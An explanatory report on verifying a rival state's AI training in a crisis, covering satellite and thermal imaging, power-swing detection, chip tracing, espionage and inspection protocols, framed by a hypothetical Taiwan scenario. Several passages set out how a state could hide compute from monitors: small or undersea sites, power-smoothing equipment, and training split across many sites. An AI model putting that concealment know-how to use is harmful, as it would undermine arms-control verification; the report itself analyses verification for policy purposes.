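# Verifying a rival's AI training during a geopolitical crisis

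## What does it mean to verify a rival's AI training during a crisis?

Verifying a rival's AI training means establishing, with enough confidence to act on, how another state or its companies are using the large computer installations that produce advanced AI models. The idea comes from arms control, where states have long counted each other's missiles and inspected each other's reactors. Most writing on AI verification focuses on the United States and China, and much of it starts from an agreement that both want to keep. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), for instance, assumes substantial political will for cooperation. In a crisis, however, there may be no agreement, each government suspects the other of lying, and leaders want answers in days.

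### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers build one in stages, starting with pre-training, in which a program feeds a neural network large amounts of text, code and images and adjusts the network's billions of numbers until it predicts that material well. Post-training turns this base model into something useful. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or do other work.

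A trained model's weights are numbers stored in a file. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on suitable chips elsewhere, so destroying the building where it was trained does not necessarily destroy the model.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run ten times that size would take about 8,000 years on one chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about two months on 50,000 such chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model one accelerator board as drawing about 1,100 watts at its peak. At that rate, 50,000 boards would draw 55 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

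The chips have also had to sit close together. In each step of a training run, every chip processes its own share of the data, and then all the chips exchange results before the next step begins. This happens about once a second, and one slow chip or cable delays the rest. Developers have therefore put their chips in single buildings or campuses with very fast links, but they may not need to do so for much longer. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each work as a single cluster, and they think a state hiding a forbidden run would choose this method.

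### Four questions inside one word

A leader who asks advisers to "verify" what a rival is training is really asking four things:

1. Does the site exist?
2. Is it running?
3. Is it training a model, rather than serving users?
4. Is the resulting model dangerous?

Each is harder than the one before.

Question 1 is about buildings. A campus that draws tens of megawatts needs substations, cooling plant and years of construction, and it is hard to hide all of that. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats large clusters as very likely to be under observation once an agreement is in force, and identifies small secret data centres as the danger. Scher and Thiergart are worried enough about such sites that they would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for hidden buildings. So the ranking by difficulty applies to sites that analysts have already found, and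 for a hidden site, question 1 may be the one they can't answer.

Question 2 is separate because a building can stand empty or wait for its chips. Electricity use helps answer it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), energy monitoring can detect large clusters and give an approximate FLOP figure. That figure estimates how much calculation the site could be doing, but doesn't show what the calculation is for.

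Question 3 is difficult because the same chips can do either job. They can also do work unrelated to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as workloads that power readings alone cannot distinguish from AI training. It also notes that, as of April 2026, no published study had quantified the resulting false alarms.

By October there was at least one estimate, from Kimpson and colleagues, whose detector looks for the regular power cycle of training. Power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, at a fairly steady pace. Inference has no such cycle, because user requests arrive at random and the serving software reshuffles its workload at every step. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the data were simulated,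 and the method needs a meter at the facility that the operator cannot tamper with. Another job with a similar power cycle would also set off the detector.

Reinforcement learning makes question 3 even harder to answer. A model in that stage can spend much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which is the same computation as inference but done for training. A site might therefore be making a model considerably stronger while looking, from outside, rather like one that serves customers.

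Question 4 differs from the others because the danger depends on what the weights can do and what people connect them to. Counting FLOP is only a rough guide, since a better training method produces a stronger model from the same compute. Testing the model directly would be better, but Scher and Thiergart see several obstacles even between cooperating states. The testers must know they have the real model, both sides must trust that the test leaks no secrets, and the test must measure the property that worries them. Scher and Thiergart think the science of such evaluations is still at an early stage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a military consequence in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Because AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

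### Monitoring, attack and crisis stability

Monitoring is collecting information about a rival's activity, with or without its consent. Verification is using that information to judge whether a specific claim is true or a rule is being followed. An analyst who logs the heat coming off a data center campus every week is monitoring it. If she uses the log to decide whether the owner has kept a promise to stop training there, she is verifying that promise.

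*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also separates monitoring from verification. It proposes a device on the connection between a data centre and the outside world that would record raw evidence of how the chips are used, which would be checked later for correctness and compliance. In a crisis, a state can monitor a rival that has promised nothing, but it has nothing to verify until the rival makes a claim or signs an agreement.

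An attack can also be preventive or preemptive. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The standard example is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq, then without a nuclear weapon, from acquiring one. A state attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue about how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Bombing a data centre to stop a training run would normally be preventive, because the rival is not yet using the half-trained model to attack.

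Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even when war looks likely. It depends as much on what the two sides believe as on what is true. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear were unjustified. Preventive and preemptive motives can also reinforce each other. If one government is considering a preventive strike on data centres and the other finds out, the other has a preemptive reason to attack.

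### Why a government might fear a sudden jump

Rendall and colleagues note that states have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. AI adds the worry that the advantage could arrive very fast. AI systems now do part of the research that produces better ones. If each generation sped up work on the next by enough, progress would keep accelerating. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and its extreme form an intelligence explosion. A government that started a few months behind might then never catch up.

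The closest outside look so far at how much AI is speeding up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it internal data and access to staff for 11 weeks. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the assessment's headline figure as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this.

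It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks.

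Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this threshold means progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR was calmer in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already passed an early-warning threshold.

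OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

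Much depends on Cotra's "if". If AI help doubles the speed of research once, the laboratory makes two years of progress per year, which is a lot but still a steady pace. For progress to keep accelerating, better models must keep raising the speed by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems lowers it. METR's comparison covers about a year of faster progress, which is a short record from which to infer compounding. METR did see AI's contribution growing, and it found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months, though it was not confident about the latter.

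The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet measured progress had not quite doubled. The two figures cover different periods, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, something other than individual output seems to determine much of the pace of progress.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides more direct evidence against a self-sustaining loop. It reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to discover, unaided, a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper they had never seen. Their best efforts reached 15% of the human method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The test covered only one technique, so the result could differ for another. But it agrees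 with what people inside the companies describe. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Infobae reports that pre-training researchers at OpenAI credited people with every central idea behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer reviewed, Wen (2026) finds that existing studies do not establish that AI self-improvement is unrestricted or reliably accelerating.

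On this evidence, AI is speeding up research that people still direct, and nobody has shown a loop that runs without them. That may not reassure a worried government, because the systems behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Invited reviewers with internal data and 11 weeks still ended up with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, so an intelligence agency working from outside should not expect a precise answer to question 4. And since METR and OpenAI measured American companies, Washington cannot infer China's pace from their results.

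Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless activity. They consider the risk of an attack much greater if a rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Some strategists expect threats of sabotage to deter states from bidding for AI dominance, an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

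### A hypothetical crisis over Taiwan

In a hypothetical crisis, China announces that its coastguard will inspect every ship bound for Taiwan, and the United States sends two carrier groups toward the island. Taiwan's factories supply a large share of the world's advanced chips, so both governments think AI is part of what is at stake. On the fourth day, American analysts notice in satellite images that a data-centre campus in Inner Mongolia, half idle for a month, is giving off heat from every hall. That evening, the Chinese company that uses the campus stops accepting new customers. One adviser in Washington suspects that China is rushing to finish a model that could break into American military networks. The president wants to know within three days whether this is true.

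The advisers are fairly confident about question 1. The campus exists and they have watched it since construction, though they cannot rule out smaller sites working alongside it. They are almost certain about question 2: the campus is running. They disagree about question 3. The company may have taken chips away from customers to train a new model, or the Chinese military may have taken over the halls to run an existing model for logistics and intelligence work. Nobody can answer question 4. The advisers' best evidence is test scores for the company's last public model, which is five months old.

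Chinese officials hold a similar meeting in Beijing. A campus in Texas is running at full power, and an American laboratory has just postponed a release, which its press office attributes to safety concerns. The officials ask the same four questions about Texas, and also whether the Americans have noticed the Inner Mongolia campus and might bomb it. On the sixth day, Beijing tells Washington through a diplomatic channel that the Inner Mongolia campus is only serving users and that no training is under way there. American officials now have a specific claim to verify, but the two governments have never agreed on how to check one.

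## What can a state find out without the rival's consent?

American officials can start checking Beijing's claim about the Inner Mongolia campus without permission. They can use US satellites and other remote sensors, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means, along with company documents, trade records, leaks and spies. Most of these sources help establish only whether a site exists and whether it is running.

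| Source | What it helps to answer | At its best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite images | Existence; partly whether the site is running | Power capacity, usually within a factor of 1.4 | Disguised or small sites; cooling hidden from above; cloud |
| Thermal infrared | Whether the site is running | Which cooling units are warm, day or night | Cloud; training and inference give off the same heat |
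| Radar | Existence | Construction progress through cloud and darkness | No information about chips or their use |
| Electricity records | Whether the site is running | Actual consumption | The utility must share them; the site may generate its own power |
| Fast power swings | Whether the site is training | A rhythm typical of large training runs | Smoothing equipment removes it |
| Chip sales | A ceiling on total compute | Totals by company or country | Smuggled chips; unknown locations |
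| Permits | Existence and planned size | Exact equipment lists | Plans change; many documents stay private |
| Staff movements | Weak hints about all four questions | A change in routine | Many innocent explanations |
| Published models | Danger, for models already released | Direct testing | The company decides what to release and when |
| Spies and cyber access | All four questions | Training logs, plans or the model itself | Uncertain access; planted information |

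### Reading a data centre from above

Much of what the public knows about AI data centres comes from the research group Epoch AI, which buys commercial satellite images and compares them with permits and company statements. Its staff often start with a news report that names only a town or county, then search images of the area for new buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together separate a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

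- cooling units, which look like rectangular boxes with fans on top and stand on the roof or around the building
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along one side
- a substation, which in China often sits inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out of it

Analysts can date land clearing and new roofs from free, low-resolution images, but they need images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit.

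Good satellite images can also show whether a building is operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a campus in Inner Mongolia, building by building. In March 2026, water vapour was visible over some of Building 1's cooling towers, which suggested that it was still operating. Building 4 had cooling towers but no vapour, and there was a crane over it. By 12 May, Epoch AI counted Building 4 as operational because cars were parked in front and some of its fans had coloured smears around them. Spinning fans produce these smears because satellite cameras usually record each colour a fraction of a second apart, and the blades move in between.

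The precision of these dates depends on how often satellites photograph the site. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger from almost three years of construction. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the group's data, draws straight lines between observations, so a month-long shutdown between two of them would not appear. A government with its own satellites can photograph a site much more often, and doesn't depend on a company that might withhold images in a crisis.

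Analysts also misread what they see. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so another team might not reach the same answer.

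Still, an outsider with a good image can sometimes correct the owner's claims. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. But satellite images suggested that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, which looks like a repost of another outlet's story.

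### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. Epoch AI gets from equipment to chips in two steps:

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the power the computers draw. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling plant also removes from power supplies and lighting. The equipment overhead covers everything in the computers besides the AI chips, such as memory, ordinary processors and network switches. For most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.74.

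The first step worked well on one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A statistical model fitted to hundreds of cooling products gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. Google's cooling and other overheads add about 20% to its IT power at peak, so the computers in that building could draw between 175 and 210 megawatts.

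For the second step, suppose analysts estimate that the campus in the Taiwan crisis has 174 megawatts of IT power and believe it uses Chinese chips rated at 1,000 watts. Each chip needs 1,740 watts, including its share of the other equipment. Dividing 174 million watts by 1,740 gives 100,000 chips.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which here means about 71,000 to 140,000 chips. Based on product specifications, the estimate of cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two in either direction (50,000 to 200,000 chips), though Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Where Epoch had other figures for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of those figures. But Epoch had partly tuned the model on them, so its predictions for new sites may be less accurate.

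If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. If that estimate is off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, the run would take between 21 and 41 days. Analysts could therefore tell a president that the campus could train a large model within weeks, but not whether it would finish before a particular deadline. These figures assume that every chip works on the same run.

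Getting the type of chip wrong could matter more than miscounting the fans. Horinger's 170 megawatts support an estimated computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole Omaha site at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. Google's site therefore has about 1.8 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Huawei's. Satellites can't photograph the chips, so analysts usually infer the type from who owns the site and what that owner had recently bought. That inference would fail for a Chinese site full of smuggled Nvidia chips.

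All these figures are for the maximum power a site could draw. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

### Heat, radar and electricity

Analysts can measure a site's heat to find out how much power it is drawing now. The older Landsat-8 satellite maps heat in pixels 100 metres across, each of which may cover a whole building. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser note that a newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, has a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night. At that resolution an analyst could probably tell which rows of cooling units were warm, and from that which halls were busy. However, cloud can hide the site for days. Heat also doesn't show what kind of work is running, because a chip gives off the same heat for the same power whether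 it is used to train a model, answer customers' queries or forecast the weather.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Analysts already use them to follow work in shipyards and could use them to follow a data centre's construction, though radar adds little once the roof is on.

Electricity records would show how much power a site actually uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the telltale pattern as a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have it too. American officials have identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. A foreign government would also need to steal the records or persuade the utility to share them, and a site with its own gas turbines might not appear in them.

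### Can anyone read the power swings of training from a distance?

All the chips in a training run pause together to exchange results, and the site's power use drops sharply each time. *EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop for an H100 at 80% within milliseconds. With a drop of that size, a cluster of 50,000 chips that draws 55 megawatts at its peak would repeatedly fall by 44 megawatts and recover moments later. For the largest sites, *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) cites swings of up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

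Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published production data on these swings in 2025. They were worried because a swing at the wrong frequency can damage generators and other parts of the grid. Power use can also vary within the high-power phase, where *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster ripples, 5 to 30 a second. Much of this literature relies on modeling because operators have released few measurements. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models next-generation sites for that reason.

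Some evidence suggests that the swings can be detected from outside. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations* cites grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one per second. If an oscillation spreads through a whole grid, a sensor plugged into an ordinary wall socket far away, perhaps in an embassy, might pick it up. Identifying the campus responsible would be much harder, particularly if several sites on the grid were training at once. The reports fall well short of showing that a foreign government could pick out one Chinese campus and tell what it was doing. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested in simulation relied on a meter at the facility, which the owner would have to accept.

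Operators are also learning to remove the pattern. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack of chips that spreads a sudden drop in power over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that runs on the chips and draws up to 800 watts to fill the dips. The program eliminated the pulses on a large training cluster.

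Operators may install such equipment for innocent reasons. Utilities dislike the swings, and *EasyRider* calls the risk of grid damage and blackouts a major obstacle to building new data centres. So a strong rhythm at the Inner Mongolia campus would be good evidence against Beijing's claim, but a smooth power supply would be only weak evidence for it.

### Chips, permits and people

A state can also use trade records to trace chips to their owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million. It had traced another 1.12 million to China as a whole, but not to specific owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for after further research. Smuggled chips would be the most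 worrying of these, because smugglers have a strong reason to keep them out of the records.

A state can use the supply chain to estimate an upper limit on a rival's total supply of AI chips. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in quantity. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will supply in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. This suggests that China is unlikely to be hiding a chip industry larger than America's, but it gives less assurance about a single training run, which might need only a small share of a country's chips.

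The press sometimes reports a chip purchase before the data centre is built. In September 2026 TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan said the chips would serve users and DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* adds that DeepSeek has not confirmed the project, which might partially open in late 2027 or early 2028. The statement about training is very similar to Beijing's claim in the hypothetical crisis, and it is just as hard to check from outside because the building would look the same if DeepSeek decided to train there.

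Permits are more useful for watching the United States than China. American developers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Epoch AI estimated that each building at the large OpenAI and Oracle campus in Abilene, Texas, uses 147 megawatts, based on six sources of different kinds whose figures ranged from 139 to 190. Chinese officials can read many of the same documents online. In China, the local government at Horinger announced that one building had passed a completion filing, but analysts can't count on such announcements in a crisis. Even a complete permit may not name the user, because AI companies often rent data centres under secret contracts.

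Staff movements get little attention in this literature. Only two of the eight proposals for verifying AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where researchers work. A state can also learn from what a rival's researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. If well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and attending conferences, an analyst might suspect a secret project. But for commercial reasons, AI companies already publish less than they once did, so their silence would be weaker evidence than the silence Flyorov noticed.

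A state can judge the danger of a rival's AI most directly by testing published models. Several leading Chinese companies release their models' weights, so American analysts can download a model and test it as thoroughly as they like. But each company chooses which models to release, and its best internal model may be months newer.

### How much of China's capacity can outsiders see?

Counts of Chinese data centres vary widely depending on what people count. Strider and SCSP (2025), an intelligence company and a think tank, cite a Chinese research institute's figure of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China by mid-2024. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives figures for 2023 of 14 national supercomputing centres, 60 "intelligent computing" centres and 633 large data centres of all kinds. Epoch AI's public database covered 86 sites worldwide in September 2026, and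 Globaia counts three of those in China.

This gap is smaller than it looks, because the 250 include projects that may never open and probably many sites too small to matter. Horinger, one of the large ones, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even so, the three sites can't be a complete list. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, and most of the sites it covers are American. Intelligence agencies presumably know more about China, though outsiders can't tell how much more.

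Epoch AI has little evidence about who uses the sites it does cover, or for what. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, with 221 megawatts of IT power. The user is "possibly" ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The evidence that the campus is used for training comes from a description by VNET, the company that runs it.

### Spies, leaks and planted stories

In a crisis, human and cyber spying are the only ways to find out, without the rival's consent, both what a site is training and how dangerous the result is. An engineer inside the company could quickly tell a state whether the chips are being used for training, which satellites can't establish even in a year. The state could also steal a log to see how far the run has got, or steal a copy of the weights and test the model directly.

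Whether a government has such access when it needs it depends largely on luck and earlier effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence as one of six possible ways to verify an agreement. The paper notes that a state may be able to use it on its own, but that its effectiveness is unclear. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spying is easier for China than for the United States, because American laboratories have been lax about security while Chinese companies work closely with a state that watches its own people. A foreign operation inside a laboratory's computers may also look like preparation for sabotage.

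A rival that expects spies can feed them false information. AI Frontiers suggests that China might understate its progress to avoid an attack. A laboratory might also overstate its progress to impress its investors or its own government. Officials can partly guard against such lies by checking informants' claims against physical evidence. Suppose an informant describes a training run on 50,000 chips, which would need roughly 55 megawatts. If the site's cooling plant can handle only 20 megawatts, the informant is wrong or the run is somewhere else. But such checks can't expose a plausible lie about what the model can do.

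Genuine leaks need checking too. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's chips and training in unusual detail. Much of the analysis checks whether the technical claims are plausible, using papers and supply-chain data. Even if Liang said everything in the transcript, he could have been mistaken or trying to persuade his audience.

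### The DeepSeek surprise

The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 is a useful test of these methods. R1 reasoned at length before answering, as OpenAI's best public model did, and DeepSeek had apparently built it much more cheaply. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to the security publication The Cipher Brief, quoted in AI Frontiers. The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had done some initial research but had not followed it with a warning. The officials' surprise is weak evidence of that, since the agencies may have issued warnings that nobody read, but it is stronger evidence that the people who would make decisions in a crisis didn't know.

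Satellites would have been little help. In its technical report on V3, the base model for R1, DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At about 1,500 watts each, including the equipment around them, those chips would draw 3 megawatts, less than many factories use. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek added that turning V3 into R1 through reinforcement learning used 512 chips and cost about $294,000. These are the company's own figures and leave out earlier experiments, so they understate the whole effort.

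Much of this was public before the surprise. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024 and published the V3 report in December, and anyone who studied both closely could have expected R1. Observers mainly misjudged how much a company could achieve with a given number of chips, and a more accurate chip count would not have corrected that. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that governments track new algorithms, model designs and training data as closely as they track chips, data centres and total compute.

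R1 shows that a company can make a model much stronger in the last stage of training with very little hardware. But R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had already released, and it gave China no decisive advantage. A training run meant to leap far ahead of every rival would probably need far more chips, which would make it easier to find by satellite.

Human sources have since told outsiders a good deal more about DeepSeek, including its plans for Inner Mongolia and what Liang said in his talk.

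### How large a site can a state hide?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers of a large AI data centre are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site must be before that stops being true:

- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs tall cooling towers or large chillers, although the computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. That combination is odd. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.
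- At 1,000, the chillers look like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket.
- At 100, everything fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

An automated image classifier had the same limit, finding every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missing all four below that size. This was one small study, and none of the owners was trying to hide their site. Intelligence agencies may do better on small sites, but disguising the cooling plant would make even large ones harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

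A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes a month on 100,000 chips would take more than nine months on 10,000. A site with 10,000 chips therefore couldn't secretly produce a large new base model during a crisis of a few weeks, but it could do a lot of reinforcement learning on an existing one.

Teague and colleagues think a secret data centre would be easiest to hide in an ordinary industrial building, where lorries and commuting staff attract no attention, and next easiest in a mine or other underground space. They also consider the seabed, where a Chinese company already runs small commercial data centres in sealed capsules off Hainan. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing undersea cables can easily carry. In most coastal waters, currents would dilute its heat so much that the surface would warm by less than its temperature naturally varies.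 Its transformers would hum, as ships, wind farms and pumping stations do, and a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, inside the rival's territorial waters.

A data center on the seabed would be hard to repair. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many faults in large clusters require a technician to remove and reinsert a part. A state would have to install huge numbers of spares or keep sending ships, which satellites can track. Laying the cables would also be conspicuous, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can do it.

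### How far can training spread over many sites?

A state might instead divide one training run among many small sites, but the sites would have to exchange results. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored in two bytes each, one full exchange moves about 2 terabytes. That takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a terabit per second, which is far too slow if the chips exchange results every second. But if each site trains on its own for 500 one-second steps between exchanges, the delay adds about 3% to the training time. The sites' copies of the model diverge during those steps, so the model may learn somewhat less from the same amount of calculation.

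Scher and Thiergart were thinking of sites with about 5,000 chips each. Ten such sites would together have the 50,000 chips needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in two months. Each site would draw perhaps 5 to 8 megawatts, below the size at which the satellite classifier worked. This calculation does not account for the efficiency lost by spreading the run across sites, and the state would still need to obtain the chips, staff ten sites and keep them all secret.

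Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that in December 2025 China switched on a network linking 40 cities, with a claimed 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services and offers no independent measurement, and a fast network between cities does not show that a frontier model has been trained across them. If the figure did hold for a frontier training run, China could spread the run across the country with almost no loss of efficiency.

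Spreading a training run across several sites makes its network traffic easier to observe. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the heavy traffic of a training run normally stays on the cluster's internal network, where nobody outside can observe it. Ten cooperating sites have to send it over long-distance cables. A spy agency with access to those cables might notice large bursts at regular intervals, even if the contents were encrypted. The operator could disguise the bursts by sending meaningless data between them, but this would make the network busier and more conspicuous.

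## What could agreed sensors and inspectors add?

Suppose Beijing follows its message about the Inner Mongolia campus with an offer to let Americans check it. An inspector inside the building could find out things that satellite images don't show, such as which chips are in the racks and what they are doing. But China would worry that American instruments might copy the company's weights, data and code, or damage the site. The Americans would worry that the operator had removed evidence before they arrived.

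Researchers have designed checks that try to satisfy both sides. The operator runs the chips and makes a claim about them, and the inspector tests the claim. Researchers usually call these roles the Prover and the Verifier.

### Shavit's proposal of 2023

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how one government could confirm that another had not trained a model above an agreed size, without seeing the other's secrets. (Chinchilla is a language model that took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.) The procedure has four steps:

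1. Each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model in its memory to the operator's own storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the data, and saves the hash where only the firmware can write.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
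3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator must produce a transcript that leads to that exact piece of the model. The two sides jointly check that the transcript is genuine, and the inspector then learns how much compute and what kind of data the run used.

The inspector receives only a hash of the model's weights, and nobody can rebuild a model from a hash. The weights are copied at random times, so the operator can't swap in an innocuous model just before each copy.

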